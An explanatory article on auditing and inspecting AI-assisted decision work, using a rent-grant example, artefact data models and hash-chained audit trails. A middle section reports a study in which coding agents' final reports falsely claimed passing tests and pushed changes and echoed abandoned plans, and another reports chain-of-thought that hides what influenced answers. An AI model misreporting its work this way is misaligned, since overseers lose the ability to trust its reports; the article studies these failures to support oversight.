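# Auditability and inspectability in AI-assisted work that depends on human deliberation

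## What auditability, inspectability and deliberation mean

Work done by people and machines is auditable if someone who was not present can later reconstruct and check what happened, who did it and on what basis. It is inspectable if someone can look at a given step, understand it and change it in time to affect the result. Accountants and social scientists devised ways of checking other people's work long before AI. Checking has become harder now that AI systems do much of the reading and drafting that people used to do before making a decision. Some decisions have value only if a person has weighed the matter, and a reader often cannot tell from the finished document whether anyone did.

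Suppose an official in a city housing office must decide on an application for an emergency rent grant. The forty-page file includes bank statements, a letter from the landlord and one from a doctor. An AI system reads the file and writes a one-page summary. It also drafts a refusal, on the ground that the applicant's income in March was above the limit, and the official signs it.

Suppose the official read the whole file before deciding. The doctor's letter explains that the March payment was three months of sick pay arriving at once. The official considered spreading it over the three months, but checked the rules, found that income counts in the month it arrives, and refused the grant. If the official had instead glanced at the draft and signed it after twenty seconds, the applicant would have received an identical refusal letter.

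Under the old routine, the letter was at least weak evidence of thought. An official who had to write the refusal could reason badly, but first had to find the income figure and the rule. A ready-made draft removes the need to find either.

*AuditWeave* (2026), a proposal for a record-keeping system, calls this kind of use "assistive", meaning that a model reads source material and proposes a conclusion on which a person then relies. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented medical example, in which an assistant drafts visit notes and follow-up plans that doctors can accept, edit or overwrite. Hospital policy requires doctors to review everything. Months later, the safety office notices delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results. Its investigators need to know, among other things, how often doctors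 accepted the drafts almost unchanged, which they cannot determine from the signed notes alone.

### The terms, applied to the housing office

An AI-assisted workflow is a sequence of steps, some done by an AI system and some by people, that ends in a decision or document that people are accountable for. In the housing office, it runs from the arrival of the file to the signature. Intermediate artefacts are the work products made along the way. Here they are the summary, the list of eligibility criteria, a table that pairs each criterion with a page of the file, and the unsigned draft. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) argues for keeping them, which requires a data model as well as storage space. Most current interfaces favour the final answer, and when they do display a model's narrated reasoning, the model may have produced it after the fact. A table of criteria and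 page numbers is better to keep because a person can compare it with the file.

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons for and against, by one person or a group, before a decision. In the example, the official deliberated for a few minutes about whether to spread the sick pay over three months. This happened in the official's head, so other people can learn of it only through what the official wrote, said or did. A note recording the rejected alternative would be fairly good evidence, and better than the time the file stayed open on the screen, since people leave files open while doing other things.

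An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions, kept so that later changes can be detected. For the rent grant, it might contain the version of the AI system, when it produced the summary, the draft text, when the official opened it, any edits, and the approval. Ojewale and colleagues want human decisions recorded in the same ledger as technical events, with the decision-maker's name, the reasons and any conditions, instead of in scattered emails. Most of their framework follows a model through training, release and operation. They add that where a model's output influences a later action, the trail should link the output to the point of decision, which is the link the housing office most needs.

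"Auditability" has a narrower meaning in writing about AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as how far an AI system can be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. The paper separates auditability from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, whether people can understand how the system reaches its outputs. It also includes "reviewability", an idea from earlier work that centres on documentation and logs giving the context in which an organisation used a system. Reviewability matters most for the rent grant, because the housing office's model could pass every test of accuracy and fairness while the official signed refusals unread, and an audit of the model alone would miss it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes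 closer to covering this problem with its principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the work and afterwards, though in an AI-assisted workflow the same requirement has to cover the people too.

*Interpretable Context Methodology* (2026) illustrates inspectability with a workflow in which each stage writes its output to a text file in a folder, and the next stage works from that file. Anyone can open the folder, read the work so far and correct mistakes directly in the files. In the housing office, the official could add the missing sentence about sick pay to the summary before the system drafted anything.

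### One property without the other

Suppose the housing office logs everything, including the exact instructions given to the AI system, and locks the logs away. The official sees only a finished draft and a button to approve it. The summary has left out the doctor's letter, and for two years nobody notices that the system drops medical letters from every file. Then an applicant loses a flat and complains. An auditor opens the logs, finds the omission within a day and can list every other case it affected. That workflow is auditable, and the auditor's work may well help to put things right. But the official had no way to catch the omission in time to keep the applicant housed.

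The reverse arrangement is just as easy to build. The screen shows the official the facts the system extracted, the criteria it applied and the pages it relied on, and the official can correct any of them. When the session closes, the software discards all of this, including the corrections, and keeps only the signed letter. A careful official does better work with this screen than with the finished draft and the button. Yet when the applicant appeals, the office cannot prove that the official was careful, or find out whether a colleague used the same screen to delete an awkward fact. Folders of editable text have a similar weakness, because an edited file holds only its latest state unless the office also keeps the earlier versions.

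A workflow can be both auditable and inspectable. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) demonstrates a literature review in which researchers record every interaction with the model and treat its outputs as provisional drafts to be checked. Even so, a researcher can approve a draft without examining it. *LAAF* (2026), a review article by Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues covering 122 studies of accountability for language models, distinguishes "ceremonial" review, a formal sign-off, from "substantive" review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. Auditability and inspectability make substantive review possible and its absence easier to detect, but they do not guarantee it.

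### Accountability needs someone who asks

People usually want a record for the sake of accountability. Accountability requires more than a record, though people often use the word as if a record were enough. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much later work adopts his definition. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body, a superior or a journalist.

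Bovens breaks the definition into seven elements. The table applies them to the rent grant, with an appeal tribunal as the forum.

| Bovens's element | In the housing office | What a record can supply |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship between actor and forum | The official and the tribunal | Names, roles and dates, so that the tribunal can call the right person |
| An obligation on the actor | A legal duty to answer the tribunal | Nothing: the duty comes from law, contract or custom |
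| Explanation and justification | Why the sick pay counted as March income | Reasons from the time, if the official wrote any |
| The actor's conduct | What the official opened, changed and signed | A good deal: versions, edits, times |
| Questions from the forum | "Did you read the doctor's letter?" | Grounds for asking, and a check on the answer |
| Judgement | The tribunal upholds or overturns the refusal | Evidence, but no verdict |
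| Possible consequences | A reversal, a reprimand, a change of procedure | Nothing |

The gaps in the right-hand column explain why Bovens says transparency does not amount to accountability. An office can publish all its logs without any particular body having the job of reading them. He also insists that consequences must be possible, though they need not be formal penalties. In many countries, an ombudsman has no power to punish but still gets people redress.

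A record has limits even for the elements it supports. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one event caused another. In their other scenario, a bank's mortgage chatbot gives a customer unsuitable advice, and the bank still has to interview staff after reading the trail. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that a log proves that a system produced an output, but not that the output was correct. In their review, they describe documentation as the available mechanism that takes the fewest resources and is easiest to mistake for accountability. They also found that, of the five dimensions of accountability they looked for, researchers address enforcement and redress least often.

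For Bovens, actors are held to account after the fact. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later book chapter, keeps that view but allows that a forum may monitor the actor during the work. Auditability therefore serves accountability directly, while inspectability fits better under what Bovens calls control, a broader notion that includes ways of steering conduct beforehand. Auditability can also influence conduct beforehand, because people anticipate judgement. An official who knows that a tribunal may one day see "opened 10:31:00, approved 10:31:20" has a reason to read the file. How strong that reason is in practice is an open question, and Ojewale and colleagues list it among those that field experiments should test.

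AI also worsens what Bovens, following the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls the problem of many hands. The vendor that built the model, the team that wrote its instructions, the manager who set a target of sixty files a day, and the official all contributed to the refusal of the rent grant. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or any member, or each person for their own contribution. Bovens thinks individual accountability is morally far more adequate, at least for sanctions. It also depends most on the record, since the tribunal has to know who contributed what.

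### Working papers and the audit trail

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem. An auditor's report may be a page or two, and investors cannot tell from it how much work the auditor did. Auditors therefore keep working papers, which record the procedures they performed, the evidence they obtained and the conclusions they reached. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, sets the standard for these papers. Its *AS 1215*, in the amended text that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires them to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand the work and determine who did it, who reviewed it, and when. The auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion, and record disagreements within the team and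 the basis for resolving them. By that standard, the rent grant file would contain the doctor's letter and a line on why it did not change the outcome.

The 2004 background document to PCAOB's *AS 1215* traces the test to government auditing, where staff of the General Accounting Office had long reviewed audits they took no part in. It also records the board's decision that auditors' initials next to each planned step should generally not be the only proof that anyone carried out the step. The board had proposed a rule, borrowed from California law, under which missing documentation creates a presumption that nobody did the work. It dropped the presumption after objections about its effect in court, but kept the principle that an oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence.

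Qualitative researchers arrived at the audit trail from another direction. Someone who draws themes out of fifty interviews cannot offer the reader a statistical test, so the reader needs some other ground for trust. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, in their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*, proposed an audit of the inquiry itself. As UConn's *Trustworthiness*, a University of Connecticut teaching page, summarises it, the auditor examines the process, to judge whether it was dependable, and then the product, to judge whether the data support the findings. Lincoln and Guba took the list of what to keep from Edward Halpern's work of 1983. It has six classes:

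- raw data, such as recordings and field notes
- products of reduction and analysis, such as summaries and working hypotheses
- products of synthesis, such as themes and the final report
- notes on the process
- material on the researcher's intentions and dispositions, including personal notes and expectations
- information on how the researcher developed the instruments, such as pilot forms

Most items on Halpern's list have clear counterparts in the housing office. The application file is raw data, the AI summary is a product of reduction, and the instructions given to the AI system are an instrument. The counterpart to the researcher's expectations is less obvious, but it would be whether the official had already made up their mind when the draft arrived. The logging guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers an agent's inputs, tools, outputs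 and rejected plans, but not what the person expected beforehand.

### Saving effort and keeping deliberation visible

Offices adopt AI systems largely to save human effort, but showing that someone deliberated takes effort. Suppose an official used to need ninety minutes to handle a rent grant, fifty to read the file and forty to write the letter. Signing the AI draft based on the summary takes five minutes, which saves eighty-five. Reading the file anyway, correcting the draft and noting the reason about sick pay takes perhaps sixty-five minutes, which saves only twenty-five. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes that organisations keep a record of each workflow that includes the total effort, with verification and repair, so that anyone can test a claimed gain.

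Recording the machine's part takes people little effort. In the folder design of *Interpretable Context Methodology*, the intermediate files exist anyway because the stages of the workflow pass information through them. Recording the human part takes more effort, and auditors made the same complaint two decades ago. Some of those who commented on the draft of PCAOB's *AS 1215* warned that a duty to write everything down would be costly and would produce more documentation without improving its quality. The board partly conceded, and auditors need not record every conversation or interim conclusion. That exemption is sensible when the reader wants to know whether the accounts are right. It is less suitable when the reader wants to know whether anyone weighed the matter, since an abandoned interim conclusion (spread the sick pay over three months, approve the grant) may be the best evidence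 that somebody did.

Keeping more records can also change the work. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". An official who has sixty files a day and must fill in a box marked "reasons" may start writing whatever satisfies the requirement, or ask the AI system to fill it in. Removing the box saves time, but the applicant then gets a letter that doesn't show how the official reached the decision.

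## Intermediate artefacts that a later reader can check

An office that wants to keep evidence of how it reached a decision already has the final letter or memo. It usually also has a transcript of what people and the AI system wrote to each other, and many systems display a running account of the model's reasoning. Storing these records costs almost nothing, but each has faults that make it hard to audit.

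### Memos, transcripts and narrated reasoning

*Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, by Josh Rosen and Seth Rosen of the software company ThruWire, calls a final memo a "lossy" rendering of the work behind it. The memo contains the evidence and the criteria, but compressed and mixed together. A reader who wants to know which criterion ruled out an option has to infer it from the prose. An AI system later asked to revise the memo has to do the same, and may infer the wrong one.

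A summary that an AI system writes about its own work is weaker still. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, AI systems that read and edit files and run commands. They compared each agent's stated plan, its final report, and the log of its actions recorded by the surrounding software. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A second model, given only the report, tried to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. Its list scored 0.20 against the log, where 1 would be a perfect match.

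Those two figures are less bad than they sound, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions could not score above 7%, however accurate it was. Developers also want short reports. The comparison with the plans is more troubling. Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Reports matched the log when agents kept to their plans, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). An auditor with only the plan and the report might find that they agreed and miss that the agent had done something else.

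Some individual claims had no support in the logs. In one report, the agent stated that all tests passed, but the log contained searches through the test files and no test run. In another, the agent stated that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. The agent may have "believed" both claims, and the study does not establish intent. All the sessions involved coding, and 83% came from Claude Code, so summaries of casework could be better or worse.

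A transcript has no such gaps if the software saves all of it, but it presents everything in the order it happened. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, the companion to the paper on artefacts, point out that a transcript mixes rejected drafts, self-criticism, search results and final text. A person can often work out which version counted, but the software cannot do so reliably. In the housing office, a transcript might contain three drafts of the refusal and two figures for March income, and the auditor would have to find out which figure the signed letter used.

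A model's narrated reasoning, or chain of thought, can leave out what influenced its answer, even though it reads like an explanation and so looks like the most promising of these records. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time. Those models date from early 2025, but the problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which frontier models gave contradictory answers, such as "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. It also reports cases, found with its own method, in which the reasoning omitted important parts of the decision.

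However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes findings that the narration tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The written steps of a long calculation may therefore be a fair guide to how the model got there. There is less reason to trust the narration of a quick judgement, such as whether a doctor's letter matters. Even a perfectly faithful narration would record the model's reasoning, but the applicant wants to know about the official's.

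### A data model for artefacts

*Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* proposes keeping the intermediate artefacts and lists seven properties each should have. An artefact should be typed, so that a reader knows whether it contains criteria or a plan, and structured in rows or sections instead of loose text. It should be addressable, meaning that someone can refer to it directly without replaying a conversation. It should be versioned and record which earlier artefacts it depends on. It should be authoritative, meaning that the system can tell whether it is current, out of date or one of several permitted alternatives. Finally, later steps should use it as input.

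The requirement that later steps use the artefact is important for auditing. Software could list anything in a table of criteria that it produces for the file and then ignores. If the next step works from the table, both mistakes and corrections in the table affect that step.

The paper describes each artefact with an eight-part record. Most of the examples below come from its case on telehealth (medical appointments by phone or video).

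| Part of the record | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which artefact this is, and which version | Criteria, version 1 |
| Role | What the artefact is for | Decision criteria |
| Type | What form it takes | A matrix of constraints |
| Payload | The content | Expand access, provided that it remains feasible |
| Dependencies | The artefacts used to make it | The claim matrix and the tension analysis |
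| Status | Active, superseded or historical | Active |
| Lineage | The step that made it, and any versions it replaced or that replaced it | Made by the criteria step |
| Scope | Where it counts as current | The baseline scenario |

The claim matrix sets out claims grounded in the sources, and the tension analysis lists conflicts that the evidence leaves unresolved. The tension analysis is probably the most useful artefact for finding signs of deliberation, because it shows which conflicts there were to weigh. An implementation can also store a hash of the payload, which is a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. An audit trail can chain these hashes to reveal tampering.

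Lineage identifies the step that produced an artefact, but the record doesn't have to include who asked for a change, their reason, or the date. An office could easily add all three. Without them, an auditor can see that version 2 of the criteria replaced version 1 but can't tell whether anyone thought about the change.

The model also distinguishes between adding an artefact and superseding one. An added artefact sits beside the existing ones, which remain valid. When a new artefact supersedes an old one, it becomes the current version, and the old one stays in the history for audit. If the applicant for a rent grant sends a second doctor's letter, the office adds it. If the bank corrects the March income figure, the corrected figure should supersede the old one, because otherwise the next draft might use either.

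Treating every change as a replacement can make a choice look like a correction. Suppose the official has one calculation that counts the sick pay in March and another that spreads it over three months. The office could keep both active until the official chooses between them. A system that allowed only one calculation at a time would retire the first when the second arrived, and the file would wrongly suggest that the first had been corrected. For roles that do allow only one current artefact, the paper recommends that the software report a conflict if it finds two, instead of silently picking one.

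### The telehealth example

A health system wants a memo on whether to expand telehealth. The AI system has produced an evidence digest, a claim matrix, a tension analysis, criteria, an implementation plan, a recommendation and the memo. A new rule then requires the first year of the expansion to be budget neutral, meaning it adds no net cost. The revision should go as follows.

1. The criteria step produces version 2 of the criteria, with budget neutrality as a hard constraint, and marks version 1 as superseded.
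2. Any step that asks for the current criteria now gets version 2.
3. The software follows the recorded dependencies from version 1 and finds the plan, the recommendation and the memo. It marks all three as out of date.
4. It rebuilds the plan, because the order of the rollout depends on the budget, and the recommendation, because the ranking of the options has changed. It then rebuilds the memo from both.
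5. It leaves the evidence digest and the tension analysis alone, since neither depends on the criteria.

A system that kept only the transcript could also produce a memo that mentions budget neutrality. But the old plan might still be on file, with first-year spending that the memo now rules out. Anyone who carried out that plan would be following criteria that nobody still held.

The paper suggests measuring how well a system revises the right artefacts. Let G be the set of artefacts that should change and R the set that the system revised. Precision is |R ∩ G| / |R|, the share of revisions that were necessary. Recall is |R ∩ G| / |G|, the share of necessary revisions that the system made. In the telehealth case G has four members, because the paper counts the criteria as well as the three artefacts built on them. A system that revises all four and needlessly rewrites the claim matrix has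 a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/4. One that revises only three of the four, leaving out the recommendation, has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4.

Low recall is usually worse than low precision because it leaves in place a conclusion that depends on withdrawn criteria. Low precision mostly wastes computation, but it also wastes people's time if someone has to review the claim matrix again.

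Another measure, authority accuracy, is the share of roles for which the system identifies the right current version. If it still treats the old criteria as current but gets the other four roles right, it scores 4/5. The paper also proposes scoring whether a system flags outdated artefacts. All these measures need an answer key, so they suit a benchmark better than an office, where nobody has written down in advance what should change. They also don't measure the quality of the work, so a system could score perfectly on all of them and still write a bad plan.

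### What testing the idea has had

*Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* is a proposal and reports no experiments. Its authors have a commercial interest, as ThruWire's *Multiplayer Harness for Agents and Humans* advertises a product in which changes to one piece of work update whatever depends on it. The companion paper reports experiments on a mechanism called execution lineage.

Execution lineage treats a workflow as a graph of steps. Each step declares its inputs beforehand and may read nothing else. The software computes an identity for every run of a step as k(v) = h(σ(v), x(v), {k(u)}), where σ(v) is the specification of step v, x(v) is a code for its inputs, the k(u) are the identities of the steps directly before it, and h is a hash function. The software reuses the saved output if the identity is the same as last time. Any change upstream changes the identity, so the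 software runs the step again.

Rosen and Rosen tried this on two versions of the telehealth task, using GPT-5.2 with three runs per method. In one, new material about recruiting staff arrived but had no bearing on the memo. In the other, someone edited the criteria to require budget neutrality and controls on utilisation. They compared the graph with a model that rewrote the memo from the old memo and the current sources, with or without being told what had changed.

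| | Rewrite, not told of the change | Rewrite, told of the change | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting material: memo left exactly as it was | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Recruiting material: irrelevant content in the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Recruiting material: time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| New criteria: memo reflects them | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New criteria: consistency of memo with other artefacts (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
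| New criteria: time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

Anyone who judged the new-criteria task by the memo alone would have rated all three methods equally. The methods differed in the artefacts behind the memo, which an auditor would check. The graph was slower on this task because it rebuilt the affected artefacts one after another.

Some of this result comes from the design, however. The graph already specified that the memo did not depend on recruiting, so nothing triggered the software to change it. The experiment does show that telling a model what changed is a poor substitute for telling it what depends on the change. Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that three runs in one domain with one model family do not support broad claims, that a better-designed rewriting method might close some of the gap, and that mistakes in the graph would reduce its advantage.

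In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026), a researcher at the AI data company Scale AI, ran an outside test of how much those mistakes matter. The test covered repair that follows recorded dependencies, but not the Rosens' system. The benchmark had 120 workflows in procurement, scheduling and resource allocation, with rules that fixed one right answer for every decision. The facts changed four times in each workflow. A model made the first plan, and a model then worked out the dependencies from the records that the planner had read. A plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right.

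With full recomputation after each change, GPT-6 Luna's plans were correct 99.4% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol's 100%. Repair guided by the extracted dependencies lowered accuracy to 87.6% and 73.3%, respectively, and saved only 3% and 10% of the cost. With dependencies from the benchmark's answer key, accuracy was 98% and 100%. On a smaller set of workflows, Retinraj deleted about 30% of the extracted links, and no plan was correct.

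The extracted links left out alternatives that the planner hadn't examined. For example, a planner can establish that supplier A qualifies without opening the records for suppliers B and C, so the links run only to A. If A later becomes ineligible, the links don't show where to find an alternative. This gap hinders repair, but it is useful to an auditor because it suggests that the planner never compared A with other suppliers. When Retinraj gave the extracting model a directory of all the available records, Sol reached 100% on 60 new workflows at 4% lower cost, but Luna reached only 84.8%, compared with 99.6% with full recomputation.

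Execution lineage requires inputs to be declared in advance, which avoids having to guess them from a log but moves the burden to whoever designs the graph. A cautious system can also avoid guessing by redoing all the work when dependency records are missing. *REVISE* (2026) describes one that made 56% fewer model calls than a full restart in tests on LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In the 48 cases without detailed dependency records, it fell back to recovery equivalent to a full restart.

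Even a complete set of links can mislead, because a link shows that one artefact used another, not that its conclusion depended on it. In the housing office, a small correction to the March income might still leave the applicant above the limit. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that a correction can make far fewer conclusions wrong than the graph marks as descendants. Tracking what each conclusion relied on reduced rework by 44–57% in a controlled test, with almost no loss of accuracy. The reduction was modest on chains of public lookup data, where nearly all the descendants did become wrong.

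The links can also fail to mark work that needs review. *CohortFlow* (2026), about an AI system that selects groups of patients from medical records, argues that when the meaning of the task changes, existing work has to be judged against the new specification, wherever it is in the graph. In the telehealth example, the evidence digest is kept because the budget rule does not alter the evidence. But a digest compiled before the rule existed may contain little about first-year costs, which are now decisive. Somebody has to read it and decide whether it is still good enough, and no dependency link will prompt them.

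### Linking claims to evidence

The artefact model helps readers trace the effects of a change, but reviewers more often want to know what supports a claim in the final document. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for finding that support. The tool runs beside an ordinary coding agent and builds a three-layer map of the session.

In the bottom layer, the software uses fixed rules to extract trace records, which are the messages, commands, outputs and file references. A model then groups these records into evidence nodes, such as a file or a command with its output, and groups the nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also draws labelled links. For example, a command "uses" a data file and "produces" a table, a change is "checked by" a test, and a finding "supports" a claim. A reviewer can click on a claim, follow the links back and open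 the original records.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two sessions. In one, an agent cleaned hourly air-quality measurements and reported how pollution varies over the day. The map linked the reported pattern to the tables and the plot, and linked those to the script that made them. It also showed that the script had failed the first time because a required software component was not installed, and that the agent had repaired the script and rerun it. A table of missing data appeared next to the results, so a reviewer could judge whether there was enough data to support them.

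In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. The agent checked how similar functions handle points that do not exist only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard, wrote another test and ran the tests again. The final message reported one passing run. The map showed which test covered which behaviour, and that the agent had added the safeguard later, which a reviewer could not have learned from the finished code.

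These demonstrations cover two sessions that the tool's developers chose and reviewed themselves, and the developers did not measure whether other people catch more errors with the tool. The upper layers are also a model's interpretation, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and may be incomplete or wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of coding agents' reports illustrates this risk. They used a model to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67% of those claims and the human coder for 36%. Agreement was only slightly better than chance, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the verdicts.

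That was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. But its errors mostly favoured the agent, which is the dangerous direction for an audit tool, so a "supports" link is probably best treated as a suggestion about where to look. A missing link may be more useful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that review screens mark any claimed outcome for which the log contains no verifying action. This would have caught the report of passing tests that nobody ran.

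### How large an artefact should be

Someone has to decide where one artefact ends and the next begins. If a single step reads the file, picks the criteria and drafts the refusal, no artefact shows the choice of criteria, so a reviewer can't question it. But if every sentence becomes an artefact with its own versions and links, a reviewer faces hundreds of them and may well read none.

*Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* recommends making a piece of work a separate artefact when a later step is likely to use it, a reviewer is likely to want to inspect or override it, or someone is likely to revise it. This usually includes evidence digests, criteria and plans, but not formatting drafts or one-off tool logs. In the housing office, the treatment of the sick pay deserves its own row in the criteria table because an official might reasonably question it and a tribunal might overturn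 it. The paper also accepts that early, exploratory work may go better without fixed boundaries, and that short tasks may not need durable artefacts.

Software that tracks changes benefits from finer divisions than people do. If a step produces several values and the next step reads only one, a link between whole steps marks too much as out of date (*Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, 2026). Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, measured this effect on generated programs with 96 behaviours each. An agent had already verified every behaviour against a reference version. When the reference changed, a check at the level of whole files flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours as possibly affected, but only about 17 were. A reviewer who gets about five warnings for every real problem will probably start to ignore them.

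The same experiment compared prose notes saying what the agent had checked and where with records that tied each claim to a hash of the content behind it, so that later changes to the content could be detected. With the smaller of two models, Claude Haiku 4.5, the hashed records led to better judgements than prose notes in all seven test programs. With the larger model, Claude Sonnet 5, they gave perfect results, but the other methods often did too, so the comparison was inconclusive. The system of Hsu and colleagues also had a verdict of "unprovable" for cases where the content had changed and the new version was unavailable. The same method could work for a housing file, where a prose note reading "income checked, page 12" would not show that the applicant had since sent in a corrected page 12.

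*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, warns that fine tracking can take more computing than it saves. However, the software need not show people everything it tracks. Kim and colleagues put a handful of phases on the screen and let the reviewer open the detail underneath. An office could likewise track every figure in a file and show the official a table of six criteria, as long as the official can trace each criterion to the page it came from.

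## Audit trails that show who did what and reveal tampering

Links between artefacts show which table of criteria a refusal letter came from. They don't show who approved the letter, and anyone with access to the files could alter them after a complaint. An audit trail is meant to record who did what and reveal any tampering. Ojewale and colleagues describe a detailed design for one and released a small open-source library that implements part of it.

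### Capture, store and use

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters report events as they happen. One emitter in the model's training software reports the settings and test scores. Another in front of the running model reports each request and response. People report their own decisions through a tool that prompts them for the details.

The store layer puts these events into one log that accepts additions but no changes. Auditors work in the use layer, where they can check the log for tampering, retrieve all events for one model, compare two releases, or export a selection for an outside body. The log can also record each export, which shows who looked at what.

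All events share a core set of fields:

| Field | What it holds | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | A unique label for the event | 4817 |
| timestamp | Date and time | 14 April, 10:31:20 |
| system | The software that reported the event | The case-handling system |
| actor | The person or program that acted | The official |
| event_type | The kind of event | Approval |
| model_id, dataset_id, deployment_id | The model, data and installation concerned | Version 3 of the summariser, as installed in the office |
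| details | Anything specific to this kind of event | Grant refused, income over the limit in March |
| prev_hash, curr_hash | Codes that tie the event to the one before it | See the worked example below |
| sig (optional) | The writer's digital signature | The official's signature |

None of the three identifiers in the middle of the table refers to a case, because the design tracks models through their life. A tribunal looking for every event concerning one applicant would have no identifier to search by. Sectors can add their own required fields, and a housing office would need to add a case number. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on a field that no event contains, nobody can determine from the log whether people followed the rule, however many events it holds. For example, if the log has no field for the documents an official opened, a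 tribunal can't use it to determine whether the official opened the doctor's letter.

The log records three kinds of human decision alongside the technical events. An approval authorises an action, such as using a dataset or releasing a model. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's assurance that something is true, such as that testing was complete. Each one names the person who decided and points to supporting documents.

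These decisions belong in the same log mainly because their order relative to the technical events often matters. Suppose a second official must check every refusal, but a manager waives this rule for two weeks while colleagues are on leave. If the waiver is in an email and the refusals are in the case system, somebody has to match the dates by hand to find refusals that went out unchecked after the waiver expired. If both are in one log, software can find them. Software can also enforce an order, such as the rule Ojewale and colleagues give as an example, that no high-risk system goes live without an earlier approval event. An approval event shows that someone approved, but linking the approval to what that person had reviewed requires additional mechanisms.

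### A chain of three events

The library protects the log with a hash chain. It uses SHA-256, a standard hash function whose codes are 64 characters long. The hash of each event covers the event's content and the hash of the event before it. The first event has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". With e for an event's content and h for its hash:

h₁ = SHA-256(e₁ + "GENESIS")
h₂ = SHA-256(e₂ + h₁)
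h₃ = SHA-256(e₃ + h₂)

Here is the rent grant as a chain, with invented four-character codes in place of the real ones.

| Event | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:58:00, AI system produces summary and draft refusal | GENESIS | a41c |
| 2 | 10:31:00, official opens the draft | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 10:31:20, official approves the refusal | 7be2 | c90f |

The applicant appeals. The official, embarrassed by the twenty seconds between events 2 and 3, changes the time in event 2 to 10:01:00, which makes the gap look like half an hour of reading. An auditor runs the checking program, which recomputes every hash from the beginning. Event 1 still gives a41c. Event 2 now gives 15d8, but the log has 7be2, so the program reports a mismatch at event 2.

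The official could anticipate this and replace 7be2 with 15d8 in event 2. The mismatch would then move to event 3, which still lists 7be2 as the previous hash. In a log with thousands of later events, the official would have to recompute the hash of every one.

### What a bare chain misses

Recomputing thousands of hashes takes well under a second, and SHA-256 requires no secret key. Anyone who can overwrite the whole file can therefore change event 2, recompute the hashes from there on and leave a chain that still verifies. The chain protects against accidents and against people who can change some entries but not the rest. It offers little protection against whoever controls the file, and in a dispute that is usually the organisation under suspicion.

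Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes event 3, events 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and nothing in them indicates that a third event existed. An auditor who replays the chain can rule out truncation only if they know from another source where the log should end. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but for truncation this is true only under that condition. Research on secure logs has long recognized this problem. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) notes that even schemes with regularly changing keys can fail to reveal the removal of the last entries, unless they add an authentication code that covers the whole file.

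*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a plain hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final event, which has no later event to check it against. It also never detected a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log from some point on and shows a different one to each reader. Each version is internally consistent, so a reader who sees only one cannot detect the fork.

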